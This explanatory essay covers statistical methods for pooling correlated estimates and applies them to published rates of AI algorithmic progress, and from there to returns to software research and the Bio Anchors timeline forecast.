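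For the sum of two errors with unknown correlation, *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing Ellipsoid (MEE) Problems* (2010) gives a similar upper bound on the variance, s₁²/ω + s₂²/(1 − ω). The ω that minimizes this bound makes it (s₁ + s₂)², so in the worst case the standard errors add. Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress adds their logarithms, so the same bound applies. With standard errors of 0.11 and 0.33 OOM, the product has a standard error of 0.35 OOM if the errors are independent and at most 0.44 OOM if their correlation is unknown.

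These safeguards address only the correlation. They still rely on each study's own error bar, and past measurements of physical constants and past forecasts suggest that such error bars are often too narrow.

### Many estimates from a few datasets

Medical and social researchers often find several estimates in one trial, for example because the trial measured the same patients in several ways. The simplest fix is to use one estimate per dataset. Analysts can average the estimates within each dataset, or choose one before seeing the results so they aren't tempted to pick the number they like. If they average, they should give the average roughly the same error as a single estimate, since the estimates are nearly copies of each other.

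*Robust variance estimation*, which Larry Hedges, Elizabeth Tipton and Matthew Johnson introduced in 2010 for pooling dependent estimates, keeps all the estimates and corrects the standard error instead. The analyst sorts the estimates into groups that don't share data and calculates a weighted mean x̄ in the usual way. The variance of that mean is then

Σ over groups (Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) within the group)² / (Σwᵢ)²

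The formula has no term for the correlations within a group. It sums each group's deviations before squaring, so the variance is larger when the errors in a group move together than when they are independent and the deviations partly cancel.

For example, suppose four studies use one database and find 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 OOM a year, while two studies with their own data find 0.7 and 1.0. With equal weights, the mean is 0.65. Treating all six as separate groups gives a standard error of 0.070, and putting the four that share a database into one group raises it to 0.089. Replacing that group with its average of 0.55 also raises the mean to 0.75, because the database now counts once instead of four times. The yearly factor rises from 4.5× to 5.6×.

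Robust variance estimation corrects the standard error but not the weights, so a popular database can still dominate the mean. It also needs many groups, because the standard error tends to be too small when there are few. Even with corrections for small numbers of groups, three is too few to trust, and published studies of AI progress don't yet form enough separate groups. The method is more practical within one study. For example, an analyst could group the 809 models in Mertens and colleagues' study by developer.

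### Pooling whole distributions

The methods so far start from an estimate and an error bar. Forecasters often give a full probability distribution, and there are two common ways to combine several. A *linear pool* averages the probabilities:

p(x) = Σ wᵢpᵢ(x)

A *logarithmic pool* averages their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the distributions after raising each to the power of its weight, then rescaling so that the total is 1:

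p(x) ∝ Π pᵢ(x)^wᵢ

The weights add up to 1 in both. Suppose one forecaster expects algorithmic progress of 0.5 ± 0.1 OOM (about 3×) a year and another expects 1.0 ± 0.1 OOM (about 10×).

| Method | Pooled distribution (OOM a year) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Two humps, at 0.5 and 1.0 | 2.4× to 13× |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.75 ± 0.10 | 3.9× to 8.2× |
| Treated as independent | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 4.3× to 7.4× |

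When the distributions are normal, the logarithmic pool is the same calculation as covariance intersection, with ω as the weight. In this example it gives 5.6× a year, a rate that both forecasters thought very unlikely. That would be reasonable if they had made moderate errors in opposite directions. But if one forecaster used the wrong data or method, the true rate is near 3× or 10×, and only the linear pool leaves both possible. Bender's proposal at Gaithersburg, to give each of the conflicting explanations a probability and average over them, was a linear pool, as is the mixture that Hanson and colleagues recommend for Peelle's puzzle.

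Averaging raises another problem for yes-or-no events, such as whether a model will pass a test by a certain date. Suppose the event has a base rate of 50%, and two forecasters each see some evidence and say 70%. Any kind of average gives 70%. But if the forecasters saw different evidence, their odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, should be multiplied, giving 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Moving a pooled forecast further from the base rate like this is called *extremising*. If both forecasters read the same report, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and 70% is right.

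How far to move depends on the overlap. When each forecaster's evidence has a bell-curve error of the same size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the right multiplier for the average log-odds is the effective number of estimates, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For ten forecasters who all say 70% against a base rate of 50%:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.98% |
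| 0.5 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 72% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

A forecaster who extremised as if these ten people were independent, when their correlation was really 0.5, would estimate a 1 in 5,000 chance of being wrong. The actual chance would be about 1 in 6.

Ungar and colleagues argue that people's probability estimates often differ because people hold different information, and that this matters more than random noise in their judgement. They model forecasters as drawing on partly overlapping sources. If they are right about a particular group, the plain average of its forecasts should be extremised, meaning moved closer to 0 or 1. If the differences are mostly noise, plain averaging is the right way to remove it. Analysts who comment on the same handful of AI papers share most of their information, so there is little reason to extremise their average forecast.

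Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a way to measure the sharing, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). They ask each person for their own estimate and for a prediction of the average estimate that everybody else will give. Suppose everyone has seen a shared figure S, each person also has some private evidence, and everyone gives the private evidence a weight of v and the shared figure a weight of 1 − v. The average estimate X then counts S as though it were fresh evidence from every person. People expect others to know S too, but they have to guess at other people's private evidence, and their best guess is their own estimate. The average prediction Z is therefore closer to S than X is. In a large group,

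X = (1 − v)S + vT and Z = (1 − v)S + vX

where T is the average of the private evidence, which in a large group is close to the truth. Eliminating S gives

T = X + (X − Z)/v

The pooled estimate should therefore move away from the prediction by at least X − Z, because v cannot be more than 1.

Suppose the shared figure is 0.5 OOM a year, the private evidence averages 1.0, and v is 0.4. People then estimate 0.7 on average and predict that others will estimate 0.58. The smallest correction raises the pooled estimate to 0.82, and the full correction raises it to 1.0. In yearly factors, the uncorrected average is 5×, the smallest correction gives 6.6×, and the full correction gives 10×. The method works for surveys of experts but not for literature reviews, because published studies don't include predictions of what other studies will find. It also fails if the private evidence itself shares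 an error, because T is then wrong too.

### Choosing by what is known about the overlap

Analysts can sometimes avoid pooling published results by going back to the original data. Lyons and Chapon (2017) advise this where possible, though it can take a lot of work. It is often easier in AI forecasting than in physics because much of the shared data is in public databases such as Epoch AI's. An analyst can merge the datasets, remove duplicate models and fit the trend once.

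When that isn't possible, the choice depends on the overlap:

| What the analyst knows | Method |
|---|---|
| One study's data lie inside another's, and the methods match | Keep the larger study |
| The size of the overlap, or enough to simulate it | Covariance matrix, with a check on any negative weight |
| Which errors the studies share, but not how strongly | Several values of ρ, with covariances capped |
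| Only that the studies probably overlap | The more precise study alone, or covariance intersection for several quantities at once |
| Which of many estimates come from the same dataset | One estimate per dataset, or robust variance estimation if there are many datasets |
| That the studies conflict even after allowing for overlap, and one may be wrong | Linear pool |

More than one row can apply, and elaborate methods aren't always worth the effort. Clemen's (1989) review of research on combining forecasts found that simple combinations often work reasonably well relative to complex ones. A covariance matrix for four studies contains six correlations, and if most of them are guesses, the optimal weights calculated from them are also guesses. Equal weights on one estimate per dataset are then a sensible default for the central value. For its error bar, the analyst can put a plausible ρ into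 the formula for the variance of a correlated average, then repeat the calculation with a higher ρ to see how much the answer depends on the guess.

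## What happens when the algorithmic progress estimates are pooled?

Anson Ho's 2026 review for Epoch AI lists four estimates of algorithmic progress with their intervals. Averaging them with the usual weights gives 4.3× a year if their errors are independent. Other defensible choices about correlation, weights and methods give results from about 2× to about 10× a year. Ho's best guess from the same evidence is 10×.

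### The inputs

The standard errors below come from the widths of the published intervals, in orders of magnitude (OOM).

| Study | Rate per year | Interval | Log₁₀ of rate | Standard error (OOM) | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 95%: 1.5× to 64× | 0.477 | 0.416 | 24% |
| Scher | 20× | 80%: 2× to 200× | 1.301 | 0.780 | 7% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 95%: 2× to 50× | 0.778 | 0.357 | 32% |
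| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 95%: 2× to 40× | 0.477 | 0.332 | 37% |

Some of these numbers are less precise than the table suggests. The 2× to 50× range for the Rosetta Stone analysis by Ho and colleagues is drawn from separate intervals for three families of LLaMA models, which are 2× to 10×, 1× to 10× and 7× to 50×. Scher's 20× is a judgement about the coming year, based partly on earlier studies. Ho also rounds the 3.5× of Whitfill and colleagues down to 3×, and using the original figures would raise the pooled rate from 4.3× to 4.5×.

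### Treating the four as independent

The weighted mean is 0.630 OOM a year, or 4.3×, with a standard error of 0.203 OOM and a 95% interval of 1.7× to 11×. χ² is 1.26, against an expected 3, so the scale factor S is 0.65. Chance alone would produce a χ² at least this large 74% of the time. Because S is below 1, the Particle Data Group's rule does not enlarge the standard error, and the random-effects model adds no extra error either.

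The studies don't conflict statistically, even though one central estimate is nearly seven times another. Their intervals are so wide that a conflict was hardly possible. For example, Scher would have had to report about 150× a year to be two of his standard errors above the pooled rate.

The pooled interval is too narrow. It is narrower than any of the four that went into it, which would be right only if the studies' errors were independent. But the studies share data, and all four mostly miss the gains from post-training. Whitfill's objection about differences in skill between laboratories could also change the 2024 estimate by far more than 0.2 OOM.

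Precision weighting also gives the most weight to the study that reports the least uncertainty. The 2024 paper originally reported an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×, which would give it 74% of the weight and produce a pooled rate of 3.4× (interval 2.0× to 5.8×). With the wider, recalculated interval, its weight is 24%.

### Lopsided intervals

The calculation above uses symmetric standard errors, although three of these intervals are asymmetric. Whitfill's, for example, extends from 3× down to 2× but up to 40×, so the study nearly rules out slow progress but provides little evidence against fast progress.

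A rough fix is to give each study two standard errors, one for true rates below its estimate and one for true rates above it, and then find the rate that best fits all four studies. That rate is 5.6×, with a 95% interval of about 2.5× to 20×.

The log-scale midpoints of the four intervals are 9.8×, 20×, 10× and 8.9×, and their weighted mean is 10×, the same as Ho's guess. Ho doesn't describe doing this calculation, and a midpoint is a poor substitute for the central estimate of a skewed distribution. Still, relying mainly on the intervals gives a much higher number than relying mainly on the headline rates.

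### One paper's choice of method

The Rosetta Stone paper contains several estimates besides its 6× figure. Two of them, 2.7× (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×) and 20× (7× to 40×), have narrower intervals than the 6× estimate, so each would get more weight in the pool.

Replacing the 6× estimate with 2.7× gives a pooled rate of 3.0×. Replacing it with 20× gives a pooled rate of 10× and raises S to 1.5, so the studies then appear to conflict. The 6× estimate is still preferable because it comes from comparing models within families. But the choice of estimate from one of the four studies changes the pooled rate by a factor of more than three, and the pooled interval of 1.7× to 11× does not account for this.

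### Adding correlation

Three of the four studies take training compute from Epoch AI's database, so it would be wrong to treat the four estimates as independent. Nobody has measured the correlation between them. The table shows results for several assumed values, with the same correlation between every pair unless stated.

| Treatment | Pooled rate | 95% interval | Weight on Scher's 20× |
|---|---|---|---|
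| Independent | 4.3× | 1.7× to 11× | 7% |
| ρ = 0.25 | 3.8× | 1.2× to 12× | −1% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 3.1× | 0.9× to 11× | −13% |
| ρ = 0.5 only among the three that share compute data | 3.3× | 1.1× to 9.6× | −7% |
| ρ = 0.5, without Scher's 20× | 3.9× | 1.0× to 14× | – |
| ρ = 0.8 | 2.0× | 0.6× to 6.4× | −39% |
| One estimate per dataset | 4.6× | 1.1× to 20× | 17% |
| Equal weights, independent | 5.7× | 1.8× to 18× | 25% |
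| Equal weights, ρ = 0.5 | 5.7× | 1.0× to 32× | 25% |
| Ho's judgement, converted from an 80% interval | 10× | 0.9× to 117× | – |

The row with one estimate per dataset averages the three studies that use Epoch AI's compute figures into a single estimate of 7.1×, with the error of one typical study. The other estimate comes from the 2024 paper, which worked from each model's size and training data.

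Once ρ passes about 0.23, Scher's estimate gets a negative weight. At ρ = 0.8, the pooled rate is 2.0×, which is lower than all four studies' estimates. The formula treats the noisy 20× estimate as a sign that shared errors have made all four estimates too high, so it corrects the other three downwards.

That reasoning fails here because it assumes that the gap between 20× and 3× comes from an error the studies share. Much of the gap probably comes from the studies' different targets and periods. A high catch-up rate is no evidence that the older paper overestimated progress in pre-training. The most easily identified shared error, in the growth of training compute, also doesn't fit the formula. It shifts Scher's rate and Whitfill's by about the same factor, so it should cancel from the gap between them, whereas the formula assumes that a shared error shifts the noisier study proportionally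 more.

The interval is also narrower at ρ = 0.8 than at 0.5, so assuming heavy overlap isn't the cautious choice here either. At ρ = 0.8, S is 1.2, which is weak evidence that the model no longer fits.

Equal weights look better for this set because they don't give extra influence to studies with overly narrow error bars, and the central value stays at 5.7× whatever the correlation. With ρ = 0.5, the interval runs from 1.0× to 32×, which is wider than the interval from precision weighting. But at that correlation the four studies carry only about as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and their stated errors aren't comparable enough to justify fine distinctions in weight.

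### How far Ho's guess is from the average

None of the averages that use the original four inputs and central values reaches Ho's guess of 10×. That guess lies inside most of the 95% intervals, so the two approaches don't contradict each other, but it is higher and much less certain than a formula's result would be. Ho adds that the answer might change from day to day.

Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50× implies a standard error of 0.55 OOM, compared with 0.20 OOM for the pooled estimate. An error common to all the studies would have to be about 0.51 OOM, a factor of 3.2, to account for the difference. An error of that size is reasonable, because Ho thinks that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

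The higher central estimate depends on post-training gains and is harder to check. Among the review's few pieces of evidence is a 2023 paper that estimated gains of 5× to 30× from individual post-training techniques. Those are one-time gains, so they can't be averaged with yearly rates. Multiplying the pooled 4.3× by Anthropic's informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training would give 13×, but three of the four studies already include part of that gain. Somewhere between 4× and 13× a year seems right for progress that includes post-training. Within that range, 10× is a reasonable choice, but it depends on a judgement about missing data and can't be derived by pooling the existing studies.

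### Returns to software research

The choice between 3× and 10× matters a lot for judging whether AI systems that do AI research could set off accelerating progress without any new chips. Forecasters call this a *software intelligence explosion*. The key quantity is the *returns to research*, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives a threshold for r from the same model of innovation that Whitfill and colleagues use, with E now standing for all research effort. The growth rate of software efficiency A is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ, and r is λ/β. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional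 to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both in logarithms. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate these rates from OpenAI's record since late 2022. OpenAI's compute spending grew by 1.3 a year in natural logs, and its staff by 0.85. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of 0.67 because it receives about that share of spending, so research effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. They use 1.1 for software progress, or 3× a year, which gives an r of about 0.95, just under the threshold.

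Ho's later review says that replacing 3× a year with 10× should raise such estimates several-fold. In this formula it raises them about 2.1-fold, because r is proportional to the logarithm of the rate, and log 10 is 2.1 times log 3. Tripling r would take progress of 27× a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Source | r | r if compute limits research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0× | Weighted, ρ = 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
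| 3.1× | Weighted, ρ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4.3× | Weighted, independent | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 5.7× | Equal weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10× | Ho's judgement | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The last column accounts for the compute that experiments need. With a fixed number of chips, more AI researchers would add labour to research but no compute for testing ideas. Under the simplest version of this assumption, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by one minus compute's share of research effort, which cuts r to about a third of its value. It is then below 1 in every row.

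This makes the uncertainty in the rate more important than its central estimate. If compute is the bottleneck, r reaches 1 only if algorithmic progress is about 33× a year. Assuming the other inputs are exact, the average of 4.3×, which treats the estimates as independent, implies a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that progress is that fast, while Ho's judgement implies about 1 in 6. An analyst who took the pooled interval literally would therefore dismiss an outcome that Ho, who compiled the four estimates, would not dismiss.

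Compute's share matters just as much. The compute-slowdown paper by Whitfill and colleagues cites the same 0.67 but assigns it to labour. That is probably a slip, since the r of 0.95 it also quotes follows only if 0.67 is compute's share. If labour's share were 0.67, the corrected r for 10× a year would be about 1.5 instead of 0.7, putting it above the threshold instead of below it.

Estimates of r vary widely across other kinds of software. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every change and record the gain in playing strength. Epoch AI converted those gains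 into equivalent computing time, used the number of tests as the measure of effort, and estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4 for AI as a whole. This is partly because they let r as much as double to account for post-training and other gains that stack on top of better training algorithms, citing Anthropic's 3×. That adjustment makes sense when starting from the older 3× for pre-training, but Ho's 10× already includes post-training, so doubling r for it would count it twice.

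A better growth rate won't fix all of the formula's problems. The formula assumes steady progress, whereas Ho suspects that progress sped up with reasoning models. If so, 10× describes the last couple of years, and dividing it by the growth of effort since 2022 overstates r. But Ho and Whitfill point out that OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so true research effort grew less than OpenAI's own and r should be higher. The threshold also strictly concerns how much compute a trained model needs to run, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on the chips, while the four pooled rates are all for training.

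### Gains that stop when compute stops

Scale-dependent algorithms reduce r further, for a separate reason from the shortage of experiments. Some measured algorithmic progress comes from making training runs larger, and that progress stops when the supply of chips is fixed, however many AI researchers are working.

If training compute grows 5× a year, the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over the older LSTM design grows by about 75% a year with no new ideas. In a rough calculation, dividing a measured 3× by 1.75 leaves 1.7× and lowers r from 0.95 to about 0.5. Dividing 10× by 1.75 leaves 5.7× and lowers r from 2.0 to 1.5. These corrections are upper limits because the 75% depends on using the LSTM as the baseline.

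Ho weighed the higher rate against this compute limit and concluded that a software intelligence explosion was less likely than it had seemed before the review, though still possible. Ho puts the chance of something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15%.

Gains from better data could affect how likely an explosion is, but Ho's two articles differ on how. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill wrote that an explosion could be less likely if most gains come from data. In 2026, Ho suggests that gains from data may depend less on the size of training runs, so AI systems might keep improving by building better training environments. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments that train models with old and new data on the same algorithms, which could measure how much of the progress is due to data.

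### The forecast that used 1.3×

Timeline models show how an error in the rate of algorithmic progress affects forecasts over a longer period. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with the brain and evolution. She then projected when developers could afford that much compute, with a median of around 2050.

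Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error in Cotra's model mainly to algorithmic progress. Cotra's forecasts of spending and compute per dollar were close to what happened. But she assumed algorithms would improve about 30% a year, and Epoch AI later estimated 200%, or 3×. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year in Epoch AI's data, against 3.6× in Cotra's model and in a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson. On a log scale, the underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of that gap.

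Cotra had very little to pool. Her main source was the study by Hernandez and Brown, which found a halving time of 16 months, or 1.7× a year. She then lowered the rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system nobody has built. Ho now makes a similar but much smaller deduction for benchmark gaming. Cotra also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

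To see what the rate does to a date, suppose that effective compute has to rise by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance that Astral Codex Ten describes, and that training compute grows 3.6× a year:

| Algorithmic progress | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra) | 18 |
| 1.7× (Hernandez and Brown, unadjusted) | 15 |
| 3.1× (weighted, ρ = 0.5) | 11 |
| 4.3× (weighted, independent) | 10 |
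| 5.7× (equal weights) | 9 |
| 10× (Ho) | 8 |

Switching between today's pooled rates moves the forecast date by two or three years, while replacing Cotra's rate with any of them moves it by seven or more. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up its own development, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

The 3× that Astral Codex Ten treats as what actually happened is the 2024 estimate, which has a very wide interval. The case against 1.3× is still good, because it lies below the lower end of all four intervals in Ho's table. The case for replacing it with exactly 3× is much weaker, and a model that did so would repeat part of the mistake in Cotra's model. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised her model at the time for using single fixed values instead of distributions for its most important rates.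 As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those many forecasters now think most likely.
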